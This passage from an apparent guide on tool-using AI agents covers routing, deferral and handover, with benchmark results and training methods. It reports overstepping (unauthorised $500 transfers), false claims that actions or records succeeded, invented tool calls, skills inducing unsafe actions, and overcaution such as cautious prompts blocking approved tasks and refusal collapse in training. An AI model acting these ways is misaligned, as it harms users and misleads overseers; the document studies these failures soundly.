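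Instructions in the prompt helped less. Telling the models to point out when no tool could be used lowered the average only to 45.1%, and it made almost no difference for ToolACE. Showing Qwen3-8B a complete example of a correct refusal, including the tool's definition, raised its wrong calls on the basic dataset from 30.4% to 63.7%. The researchers suspect that another fully specified tool in the prompt strengthened the bias.

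### Reasoning and frontier models

Letting the models reason before they answered reduced wrong calls, but many remained. On a subset of cases with one extra input, the rate of wrong calls fell from 47.2% to 30.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 50.8% to 29.2% for Qwen3-14B. Without reasoning, the larger Qwen3-32B made wrong calls in 62.2% of cases with one extra input, the highest rate of the four Qwen sizes.

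There seem to be no published SABEval results for frontier models. The closest evidence is from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 hosted and open models on pairs of tasks that differed in one respect. In each pair, the agent could complete one task but should stop on the other, and it passed only if it handled both correctly. In one category, the agent should stop because it lacked a tool it needed.

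| Model | Pairs handled correctly when a needed tool was missing from one task |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% |

Both Claude models in the table and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped on every impossible task whose possible twin they had completed, so their remaining failures came from tasks they should have completed. This category was the easiest of the benchmark's eight and had fewer than 40 pairs. The tools that remained also didn't necessarily have inputs matching the request. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing.

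*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that models it describes as top-tier used a tool 19.8% of the time on average in tests where every available tool was irrelevant. That is over a hundred times the highest rate for random tools in SABEval, perhaps because the irrelevant tools in these tests resembled the requests more closely. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may do better. A developer can easily check by copying a tool, keeping its inputs and changing its purpose. If the copy is the only tool available for a request meant for the original, the model should refuse to use it.

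### A habit of calling something

Some models call a tool whenever one is available, whether or not its inputs match the request. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 250 of these tasks, the model should have answered directly, although the prompt listed tools for that field. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool in 98.4% of these 250 tasks and Llama-3.1-70B in 77.7%. None of the other 17 models did so in more than 1.6%.

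Model size doesn't explain the habit. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about as large as the bigger Llama model, made no unnecessary calls. Training can apparently remove the habit, at least for plainly unrelated tools. Watt-Tool, which was trained from Llama-3.1-8B, never called a random tool in SABEval.

The 17 restrained models more often made the opposite mistake, with no valid call in 12% to 29% of the tasks that needed a tool. Their restraint may also depend on the tool. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), several models called a calculator for nearly every problem in a synthetic arithmetic set, including problems they could solve alone and some where the call made the result worse.

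Soni's 250 tasks needed no tool, so they don't measure how often models misroute requests they can't handle alone. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) comes closer by breaking down each model's errors. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for 24.1% of Grok-4's errors and 8.0% of Gemini-2.0-Thinking's, while refusing accounted for 3.7% and 24.6%. These are shares of each model's own errors, so they can't be used to compare how often the two models misroute. But a developer who replaces one model with the other should expect a different mix of misrouting and over-deferral.

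### Descriptions that exaggerate

In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) investigated why models choose the wrong tool by planting flawed copies of real tools, called canaries, among an agent's working tools. Each canary had one kind of flaw, such as outdated information or a required input that the agent couldn't supply, so the researchers could tell what the agent had overlooked when it chose one.

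Copies with exaggerated descriptions, which the researchers call capability mirages, misled the six hosted models most often. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 chose a converter that advertised "research-grade" accuracy over the ordinary one. On average, the hosted models chose a capability mirage in 21.6% of the tasks that included one, compared with 9.4% for the next most often chosen kind of copy. GPT-4.1 did so in 57.9% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 rarely did. When the researchers toned the wording down to "optimized variant with extended precision", GPT-4.1's rate fell only to 49.2%.

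These tests always included a suitable tool, so they measure how strongly exaggeration draws a model away from the right tool, but not how often it leads a model to call a tool when none fits. The models also had only the descriptions to go on, so choosing the converter with the better advertised accuracy may have been reasonable. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found an even larger effect of wording, with some edits to a tool's description making GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it up to ten times as often. If an expense tool is falsely described as handling "all questions about relocation payments", a model that sends it the tax question has read the description correctly, and only the tool's developer can fix the error.

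### How a wrong choice becomes a confident answer

SABEval records whether a model starts a wrong call, but not what the model tells the user afterwards. Research on skills and tool results suggests how the error could affect the reply.

A skill's author writes instructions for requests that belong to the skill. The instructions for expense claims might begin with "Identify the type of cost" and have no step for a request that isn't a claim. An agent that follows them has already assumed that the request is a claim, and may reinterpret the user's words to fit that assumption.

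In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) found that procedures can override correct readings in this way. They ran office tasks with and without skills, using three combinations of model and agent program. They then examined 81 cases in which an agent answered a question about US Treasury documents correctly without skills but wrongly with them. In 59 of these, they concluded that a skill had led the agent to the wrong table, figure or definition. One question asked for the difference between public-works spending in 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the agent subtracted 407 from 549 and correctly answered 142. With skills, it followed one for navigating documents, used 949 instead of 549 for 1934, and answered 542. The subtraction was correct both times, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

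The study shows how a procedure can displace a correct reading, but because its skills were meant for the tasks, it doesn't measure how often this happens when a request is misrouted. One author classified the cases, and each task ran only once per condition, so some of the 81 cases may be due to chance.

In 14 of the 81 cases, the agent never opened a skill, and Tank and Nama attribute the change in its answer to the skill descriptions alone. For a question about customs duties, the agent correctly answered 37.7% without skills, but answered 38.8% with each of three skill libraries installed. It opened none of the skills, but two of their descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs". An unsuitable skill may therefore affect an answer even if the agent never opens it.

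A tool's output can hide the mistake too. The Nintendo tool would return a valid price for a valid region, with no error message to show that the user had asked about another console. Models also tend to rely on what tools return. In the tasks that needed a tool, Soni deliberately made the returned value contradict what a model might remember. The 17 restrained models called the tool but disregarded its result in only 0.7% to 5.5% of these tasks. This reliance is desirable when the tool is the right one, but with the wrong tool it would put an irrelevant figure into the answer.

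An agent can still recover if it notices the problem. In the canary study, 52% of the runs that switched from a flawed copy to a proper tool completed the task, compared with 16% of those that didn't. When no specialist covers the request, the agent has no proper tool to switch to, so it has to recognise that it should defer.

A specialist may also run on a model fine-tuned for a narrow job. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, found that public training data could make a small model reluctant to call tools or reluctant to decline, depending on how they filtered the data. A sub-agent trained only on requests it can handle might likewise become less ready to hand others back. Kovalenko and Redchych measured the calls that models made, not how confident the models sounded, so their results don't show whether narrow training makes a specialist more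 confident outside its field.

### How much harm unsuitable skills do

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested this most directly by removing the skills made for its tasks and leaving agents with only general-purpose ones. Kimi's success rate was 19.8%, compared with 21.8% without any skills, and Qwen's was 19.7%, compared with 20.5%. Claude, which used skills in only 16% of runs, still scored 3.0 points higher than it did without skills. The losses are small and could be due to chance, but the pattern fits the paper's explanation that stronger models are better at ignoring skills that don't help.

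Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, found that agents could use many wrong skills without solving fewer tasks. As the number of available skills rose from 5 to 100, the share of used skills that the benchmark listed as right for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but task success barely changed, from 36.4% to 39.3%. The right skill was always available, and even with 100 skills to choose from, agents still used more than half of the right ones, so most of the wrong skills were probably used in addition to right ones. An agent with no suitable skill has no right one to protect it from the effects of using a wrong one.

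Bad instructions did more damage. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave agents skills written entirely from failed attempts at the same tasks. Success fell by between 2 and 11 percentage points in all six combinations of model and benchmark. They also used a language model to classify each run. It labelled 10.0% of runs with skills as cases where the agent had misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance. It gave the same label to 0.8% of runs without skills, presumably in error.

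Skills on the right subject can be more dangerous than plainly unrelated ones, because agents are more likely to follow them. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) traced 125 failures by Claude Opus 4.6 to the skills it had loaded. In 86 of them, a skill on the right subject led the agent to get a required part of the task wrong, leave it out or run out of time. For example, one agent was asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP but followed its skill and gave a ratio, so every value was 100 times too small. Only two failures came from applying a skill outside its scope, but this doesn't show that misrouting is rare, because the researchers had searched for skills whose descriptions closely resembled those of skills already suited to the tasks.

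Irrelevant guidance can distract an agent. In an example from *Not All Skills Help* (2026), a rule about checking Spotify playback and another about side effects distracted the agent from a size limit the task required. The agent succeeded once the researchers hid both rules.

Skills may affect safety as well as accuracy. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared randomly chosen harmless skills with neutral text of the same length. Agents took more unsafe actions with the random skills in 11 of 15 set-ups. If the skills made no difference and the set-ups were independent, a count of 11 or more would occur about 6% of the time. Skills that matched the request raised the rate of unsafe actions further, so a good match doesn't make a skill safe to follow.

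In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu and colleagues found that agents sometimes overlook skills. A developer who responds by pushing agents to open skills more readily should also measure what happens on requests that no skill covers.

### The relocation-tax question

Suppose the company replaces the office assistant's expense skill with a tool that takes an amount, a type of cost and a date. An employee writes, "I got £6,000 for my relocation on 3 March. How much tax will I owe?" This message gives a value for every input. The shorter question used earlier, "How much tax will I owe on my relocation payment?", leaves the amount and date empty. If SABEval's results carry over, the assistant is more likely to call the tool wrongly when it gets the more detailed question.

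The tool compares the amount with the company's ceiling for relocation costs, say £5,000, and returns "Allowed: £5,000. Excess: £1,000." Both figures are correct for an expense claim. The assistant needs a taxable amount for its answer and mistakes the excess for it, so it replies that the employee will owe tax on £1,000. An employee who checks the policy will find the same ceiling and excess, which makes the answer look verified.

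The developer could make this less likely by replacing the date with something that only a real claim has, such as a receipt number. In SABEval, replacing an input reduced wrong calls far more than adding one. Some models still choose a tool when they lack an input it requires. In 24.5% of tasks in the canary study, Llama-3.1-8B chose tools requiring an access key it didn't have. Qwen3-8B did so in 29.2% of tasks, and the hosted models averaged 0.8%. The tool itself should therefore reject a call without a valid receipt number.

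The output could also state its limits. "Excess over the company's reimbursement ceiling: £1,000. This is not a tax calculation" is harder to misuse than "Excess: £1,000". If the company handles expense claims with a skill, the skill's first instruction could be to hand back any request that isn't about reimbursement. None of the studies above tested these last two changes, so the developer should try them on tax questions with and without amounts and dates, and on genuine claims to check that the assistant still handles those.

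## Choosing what to do when no specialist fits

Once the office assistant recognises that no specialist covers the tax question, it still has to reply to the employee. It can ask a question, answer from general ability, do whatever part a specialist covers, look for another specialist, hand over to a person, or decline. The right choice depends on the risk, why no specialist fits, and whether somebody else can do the job.

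### When each response is right

The assistant should ask when the user can supply what is missing. That may be a choice between two specialists, as with the cancelled trip to Oslo, or a detail that a tool needs. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that the tool's own list of required inputs should determine what counts as missing. "Give Sarah a bonus" doesn't specify which Sarah, how much or why, and a question that asks for those three details is easier to answer than "I need more information". Asking can also help when no specialist covers a request as worded. If an employee wants a coach to Leeds and travel booking handles only trains, flights and hotels, the assistant can ask whether a train would do.

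The assistant can answer from general ability when a task is low-risk and requires no company data or action, as with the retirement speech. It should say what the answer is based on, especially if the user might think it reflects company policy.

If specialists cover only part of a request, the assistant can do that part and say which parts it could not do. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) describes a product-information agent that works this way. Its output has one field for the questions it answered and another for those that someone else must answer. Because the fields are separate, the application's code can forward the unanswered questions without anyone having to find them in a paragraph of text.

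Looking for another specialist makes sense because the right one may be installed but missing from the list the agent sees. But installing a new one can give the agent new instructions or access to another system, so whoever is responsible for the agent should approve it first.

The assistant should hand a request to a person when a mistake would be serious and that person can do the job. If nobody can, the assistant should decline and say what remains undone. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) uses a fixed refusal for out-of-scope requests in its customer-support design. Fixed wording keeps the model from inventing a policy, but it's less helpful than a refusal that tells the user where else to go.

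### A decision procedure

The assistant can choose among these responses in six steps:

1. Split the request into parts and check whether a loaded specialist covers each one.
2. If one specialist covers a part and the request contains the details it needs, use that specialist.
3. If several specialists fit or a required detail is missing, ask one question that names the options or the detail.
4. If none fits, search the whole library. If the search finds a suitable specialist that the company has approved, load it and return to step 2.
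5. If there is still none, answer from general ability when the task needs only text and a mistake would be harmless and easy to notice.
6. Otherwise, hand over to a person who can do the job or, if there is no such person, decline.

The assistant should go through these steps for every part of the request before it does anything irreversible. The five requests from the first section then get these replies:

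| Request | Response | Wording of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Train to Leeds | Use travel booking | "There are seats on the 8:15 and the 9:45 on Tuesday. Which shall I book?" |
| Cancelled trip to Oslo | Ask | "Shall I cancel your hotel, claim back what you've paid, or both?" |
| Tax on a relocation payment | Offer a handover or a general explanation | "I can't work out your tax, and our relocation rules don't cover it. I can pass your question to payroll, or explain in general terms how such payments are taxed. Which would help?" |
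| Retirement speech | Answer from general ability | "Here's a draft. I don't know much about Maria's career, so I've left gaps for you to fill in." |
| Flight to São Paulo and a visa | Name the gap, then do the covered part | "I can book the flight, but I can't apply for the visa. The cheapest fare is non-refundable. Shall I book it now or wait until you have the visa?" |

Travel booking has already run and found the two departures, so the question about the train is not a deferral. The tax reply offers a choice because the assistant can't tell from the wording whether the employee is curious or filling in a tax return.

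The order of the work matters in the São Paulo request. If the assistant books a non-refundable flight and then mentions the visa, it has been honest, but the ticket may be worthless without a visa. If the employee can cancel the ticket for free, the assistant can book first and reply, "Your flight is booked, and you can cancel it free until Friday. I haven't applied for a visa."

### Checking before the first irreversible step

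Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call their proposal informed abstention. The agent pauses before a tool call whose conditions are not met, names the unmet condition and takes a specific step to resolve it. They distinguish three kinds of gap:

- A specification gap is a missing input, and the agent asks for it.
- A verification gap is a fact the agent can't confirm, such as whether a server has restarted. The agent makes one limited check and hands over if that doesn't settle the matter.
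- An authority gap is a missing approval for a binding or high-impact action. The agent states exactly what it is about to do and asks for permission.

The agent has to pause before it calls a tool because some actions can't be undone, and an early mistake can limit later corrections. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian therefore put the checks in code that runs after the model chooses a tool and before the tool runs. An instruction in the prompt is weaker, since the model may misjudge when it applies, and hostile text in a document may override it.

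The test covered 144 simulated scenarios in human resources and server administration. The agent should have stopped in 120 of them and gone ahead in the other 24, where the user had given explicit approval. Each of seven models ran in three setups: with a prompt that told it to proceed without delay, with a prompt that advised caution, and with the checks in code. The table gives the share of hazardous actions blocked, then the share of approved tasks completed, for four of the models.

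| Model | Told to proceed | Told to be cautious | Checks in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

Advice in the prompt made GPT-4o safer, but it completed only one of the 24 approved tasks. With the checks in code, all seven models blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions and completed between 75% and 92% of approved tasks. According to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, agents in the remaining hazardous cases refused before calling a tool, so the checks never ran and left no record.

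The checks may not account for all of the recovery in completed tasks. The prompt in that condition also included an instruction not to ask again if the user had already confirmed, which the cautious prompt lacked. Testing the cautious prompt with that instruction added, but without the checks, would show how much the checks contributed. There were also only 24 approved tasks, so each one changes the result by about four percentage points.

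The balance between safety and usability changes in ordinary traffic, where far fewer than five requests in six are hazardous. With the checks, Llama's rate of blocked hazardous actions was 37 percentage points higher than with the prompt to proceed, but its completion rate for approved tasks was 17 points lower. If 50 of 1,000 requests were hazardous, the checks would block about 18 more harmful actions and obstruct about 158 more legitimate tasks. By the cost rule, they would be worthwhile only if one harmful action were worse than about nine obstructions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian say developers can adjust this balance by making the approval check stricter or more lenient, but their results cover only one setting.

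None of the three checks tests whether the tool is relevant to the request. The detailed tax question in the previous section supplied every input for the expense tool, and the tool needs no approval because it only performs a calculation, so the call would pass. A developer who adopts this design should add the scope check at the same point in the code.

### What a handover should contain

A person who takes over needs the request in the user's own words, what the agent tried, what is missing, and what the agent has already changed. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add the decision that the person has to make. The list of changes matters because someone who doesn't know about a booking may make it twice or fail to cancel it. For the São Paulo request, assuming the employee chose to book the flight first, the note might read:

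> The employee said, "Book my flight to São Paulo and get me the visa." I booked the flight for the 12th, and it is refundable until Friday. I found no visa specialist in the full library. I don't know the employee's nationality or the purpose of the trip. Could you decide who will handle the application and tell the employee before Friday?

The agent must also make sure the note has reached someone. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) tested 19 current models in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, blocking every change an agent tried to make to a simulated company's records. In one task, a user asked the agent to add a note to a patient's support ticket and tell the clinic that the record was up to date. The system rejected the note with an explicit error, so the agent should have reported the failure. False claims about actions or records were the most common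 violation across the benchmark. They occurred in 290 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, and every model made at least one.

An agent might make the same kind of false claim about a handover, telling an employee "I've passed this to payroll" when the message failed to send. *CRM-Agent-Bench* guards against this by requiring the reply to include the real case number, its status and the team that received it. The application's code should copy these details from the ticket system and let the assistant announce a handover only once they exist.

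### A chatbot that answered a question it should have passed on

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But a page linked from the reply stated the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but couldn't get the refund.

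In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another, so a link to the correct policy did not excuse the wrong answer.

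The decision doesn't explain how the chatbot worked, so the cause of the error is unknown. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) uses the case to illustrate confabulation, in which a system that doesn't know an answer invents one that sounds like real policy. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the day of the chat and learned the approximate discounted fare, but there was no evidence that the representative mentioned whether customers could apply after travelling. Handing that question over to the representative would have given them a chance to correct the mistake.

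### How well agents ask

When nothing available meets a request, agents often fail to ask whether the user would accept an alternative. In *HoosierHelp*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as advisers who match people with social services in Indiana. The agents searched 3,971 real services and talked to users simulated by another model. In half of the 240 conversations, no service met the user's stated conditions. In those conversations, the user would accept an alternative, such as a different time, but revealed this only if the agent asked.

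| Model | Right service chosen, stated conditions could be met | Right service chosen, agent had to ask for an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 82.5% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.2% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 85.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.8% | 30.0% |

Li and colleagues explain that when a search returned nothing, many agents stopped there, relaxed too many conditions at once, or left out earlier conditions when they searched again. A good agent changes only the condition the user agreed to relax. The limit of eight turns may account for part of the drop, since six of the seven models averaged about seven turns when they had to ask for an alternative. It doesn't explain the largest drop, which was for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because that model averaged fewer than five turns.

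Some of the simulated users asked for something the agent couldn't do, such as paying a utility bill, though a service that helps with bills would have met their need. All seven models chose the right service less often for these users than for cooperative ones, by 2 to 31 points. Every conversation had a suitable service to find, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents stop looking and decline when no service fits.

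Agents can also ask one another questions. AgentAsk, a small model developed by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), reads each message that one agent passes to another and decides whether to ask one before the work continues. The researchers first classified the errors in 824 logs. Wrong intermediate results made up 36.8%, missing details 29.1% and unclear references 27.3%. The other 6.8% were capability gaps, in which an agent received work outside its abilities.

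Adding AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems raised their average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 points on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Using GPT-5 to ask the questions instead raised it by 4.4 to 4.7 points but took longer and cost more. On one mathematics test, GPT-5 increased the response time by 29% and AgentAsk by 8%.

A single question settled 82.5% of the cases with missing details but only 49.5% of the capability gaps. This difference is expected, because an answer can supply missing details but not an ability the agent lacks. If the expense specialist receives the tax question, learning the amount and date won't help it calculate tax. These rates count cases that AgentAsk classified as needing no second question, so the first answer may still have been wrong.

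### Two ways to route an unclear request

A router's rules determine which of these responses are available. Pirmoradi, Momeni and colleagues (2026), in *Scriptorium*, describe a library-search system with seven agents for jobs such as summarising papers and formatting references. Users can address an agent by name. Otherwise, a language model picks one and outputs a confidence score. If the score is below 0.7, the system prompts the user to clarify and lists all active agents.

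Some agents also have checks that run before any call to a model. If a user asks the summarising agent for a summary without attaching a document, the system replies that it needs one. Code detects the missing attachment, so this refusal doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

The customer-support router described by Dumitrescu and colleagues must send each request to exactly one of five specialists and is not allowed to ask the user anything. The specialists handle disputes, product recommendations, product questions, returns and escalation to a human reviewer. If none of the first four covers a request, the router can send it to the escalation specialist.

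The library system would suit the Oslo request, since the employee could see both relevant specialists and choose. It suits the tax question less well, because the employee might reasonably pick expense claims from a list of the office assistant's four specialists. The list should therefore include a "none of these" option that triggers a handover. Listing every specialist also becomes impractical when there are a hundred.

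The support router would handle the tax question well if it recognised that no specialist covered it, because it could escalate immediately. But it would have to guess what the Oslo request meant or escalate a question to a person when the employee could have answered it in a few words. With only one specialist per request, it would also have to choose between booking the São Paulo flight and escalating the visa, unless the escalation specialist dealt with both.

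Neither design has been shown to work better for users. Pirmoradi and colleagues are still planning their user study. Dumitrescu and colleagues used the support router to test methods for improving prompts automatically, and some of the rewritten prompts left out escalation or sent returns to the disputes specialist. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the original prompt scored 79.8% on the test set and two rewritten versions scored 76.3% and 72.3%. These scores combine several measures, including reply quality, so they don't show how often the router chose the right specialist. Tuning such a prompt therefore requires a separate check that it still escalates when it should.

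An assistant can combine the two designs by asking a question when several specialists fit and escalating when none does. The decision procedure above does this, but it runs a search and may give a general answer before escalating.

### The burden of questions and handovers

Frequent questions and handovers can make an assistant not worth using, because a user who has to confirm every step may as well do the work, and handovers give work to other staff. *What Students Actually Ask* (2026) examined a student-support system that combined automation with human help. One administrator handled 72.7% of the queries resolved by an identifiable person (1,024 of 1,408). The slowest tenth of queries took more than 242 hours (about ten days).

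Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian reply that the drawbacks of an interruption are immediate and visible, while the harm from an unauthorised action often appears later and is hard to trace to the agent. A company that measures only completed tasks and speed will therefore tend to remove too many pauses. This is a good reason to record harmful actions alongside interruptions, but it doesn't justify every question. The cautious prompt led models to ask again after the user had agreed, which added work without making those approved tasks any safer.

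An agent should ask only when the answer would change what it does, and it should remember approval the user has already given. This can reduce the burden on the user without losing the benefit of asking. AgentAsk's training includes a penalty for asking too often. When the researchers removed it, accuracy on a programming test fell from 83.6% to 81.3% and responses took longer.

The student-support system escalated 46 queries because they were too ambiguous, and 25 of those were stray control codes with no question in them. Removing such messages automatically before handover would leave staff more time for real requests. The assistant should also tell the user how long a reply is likely to take. An employee who flies to São Paulo next week can't wait ten days for someone to look at the visa request, and may do better to contact the consulate directly.

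## Training an agent to defer

Code that checks tool calls before they run can block a bad call, but it doesn't make the model less likely to attempt another. That tendency comes partly from training. Developers teach models to use tools with thousands of worked examples, most of which pair a request and a list of tools with a correct call. Of the public training sets that Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) reviewed in *When2Call*, only one included requests for which the right tool or a necessary detail was missing. A model trained mostly on correct calls can learn to call a tool just because some are listed.

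### Four possible replies

Ross and colleagues at NVIDIA built When2Call to measure and correct this weakness. Each test item has a request, a list of tools (which may be empty) and four possible replies. One answers directly, one calls a tool, one asks the user for a missing detail, and one says that the model can't answer. Every request needs live information, a database or some other tool, so the direct answer is always made up. Earlier tests mostly recorded only whether a model called a tool, so a model could pass by making no call and inventing an answer, such as a forecast of tomorrow's weather.

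In *When2Call*, Ross and colleagues started from requests with a known correct call and had the language model Mixtral 8x22B write two altered versions. For the first, they picked an input that the tool requires and told Mixtral to rewrite the request without it, so that the right reply is to ask for it. For the second, Mixtral read the tool's description and wrote a related question that the tool couldn't answer. For example, a tool that looks up student records might be paired with a question about grades. The prompt told Mixtral to include all the necessary information in this question, so that only a suitable tool is missing. Ross and colleagues estimate that 92% of all the questions are sound.

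A model that always called a tool would get 35% of the 3,652 test items right. Llama 3.1 8B got 44% and Qwen 2.5 72B got 49%. When the list of tools was empty, Llama 3.1 8B chose a tool call 67% of the time. The Qwen models chose tool calls less often, but they hardly ever chose the reply that said they could not help. Instead, they chose to make up an answer or ask for more information.

Later models vary widely. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 but 42.3% for the popular open model Qwen3-235B-A22B. The Qwen model chose an invented call for 83% of the items with no tools.

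### Learning from examples and from comparisons

Ross and colleagues used their training set for both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Supervised fine-tuning takes a request with one correct reply and makes that reply more likely. Preference training takes a better and a worse reply to the same request and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. For the question about tax on a relocation payment, the better reply might be "I don't have a tool for working out tax" and the worse one a call to the expense tool. Fine-tuning on the first reply alone would leave out the specific mistake the model should avoid. The researchers used a version of preference training called reward-aware preference optimisation, which also takes account of how much better the preferred reply is.

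When2Call trained three versions of two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The baseline was fine-tuned on ordinary tool-use data. The second version was fine-tuned on the same data with When2Call examples mixed in, and the third was the baseline with further preference training on When2Call.

| Model and training | When2Call score (macro F1) | Invented tool calls | Correct calls when a tool fits | Irrelevant tools left alone |
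|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, baseline | 29.7 | 16% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, fine-tuned on When2Call | 48.1 | 4.3% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, preference training | 51.0 | 1.9% | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, baseline | 31.9 | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, fine-tuned on When2Call | 49.4 | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B, preference training | 52.4 | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Macro F1 averages a model's performance over the types of reply, so a model that never replies that it can't help scores badly even if it calls tools well. The last two columns come from a separate benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). They matter more than the When2Call score, because When2Call's training and test items were generated with the same method.

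Fine-tuning made both models better at ignoring irrelevant tools but worse at calling suitable ones, by 6.2 points for the 4B model and 4.7 for the 8B. Preference training avoided this loss in the 8B model, but the 4B model still lost 3.9 points. When a judge model classified free-text replies instead, the preference-trained 8B model scored 66.1, slightly above GPT-4-Turbo's 64.6, so a small model could match a far larger one of the time on this narrow skill.

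The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the two methods also used different data. The preference set included extra pairs in which both replies called the right tool but one had a missing input, a wrong value or too few calls. Those pairs may have protected the models' ability to call tools. Fine-tuning on the correct calls from those pairs would have shown how much the extra data contributed.

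### How many examples of deferring

Too many examples of deferring teach a model to defer on requests it could handle. Ross and colleagues saw this when they paired tools at random with unrelated questions and added the pairs to the 4B model's training data. The model's When2Call score rose, but it called suitable tools less often. Further training for general helpfulness made the problem worse.

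The researchers got the best overall results from fine-tuning with two examples of calling a tool for every example of asking a question or admitting inability. The preference data had 4,500 requests for which a call was right, 3,000 that required asking the user a question and 3,000 that no tool covered. They mixed this data in equal parts with the pairs of correct and faulty calls.

These figures are a reasonable starting point, but they come from tuning against benchmarks. A company that gets few out-of-scope requests may need fewer examples of deferring, though nobody in this field has measured how the best ratio depends on how often such requests arrive.

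### Rewards that make deferring worthwhile

Reinforcement learning scores each of a model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A common scheme gives 1 for success and 0 for anything else, so deferring scores the same as a wrong action. Trying therefore has a higher expected score than deferring, even when the chance of success is tiny.

A third value changes this. Suppose success earns 1, deferring earns 0 and a wrong action earns $-k$. If the chance of success is $p$, attempting the task has an expected reward of $p - k(1-p)$, which is positive only when

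$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With $k = 0$, the agent maximises its expected score by always attempting the request. With $k = 1$, it should attempt only when its chance of success is above 50%, and with $k = 9$, only above 90%. This is Chow's reject rule with the zero point moved from success to deferral. Compared with succeeding, deferring loses 1 point and failing loses $1+k$, so a developer who considers an error ten times as bad as a deferral should set $k$ to 9.

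In *TruthRL* (2025), scoring answers only as right or wrong quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while a three-valued reward with $k = 1$ preserved it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) varied the penalty for a 4-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems.

| Penalty $k$ | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
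| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The first step nearly halved the errors and reduced correct answers by only one point. Going from 1 to 10 lost about seven correct answers for each further error avoided, which is worthwhile only if avoiding one error matters more than getting seven correct answers. The same researchers found that 11 frontier models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time when a prompt merely stated the penalty, even when it was 100 points.

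Each penalty produces a model suited to one balance between errors and deferrals. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that if the consequences of errors or deferrals change, a team generally has to retrain the model or switch to another. Mohamadi and colleagues tried training a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt, but changing the penalty had only a weak effect on its behaviour. This is a serious limitation for an agent whose specialists handle tasks ranging from showing a leave balance to paying out money.

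### Why a penalty can teach a model to refuse everything

High penalties can also make a model decline too often during training. On logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues' model learned to decline every question when $k$ was 20. With $k = 10$, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, then recovered and declined only 10% of them by step 300. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse and traces it to the way training compares several replies to the same question. When every attempted answer in a group is wrong and another reply abstains, abstaining looks best, and these groups dominate what the model learns about abstention.

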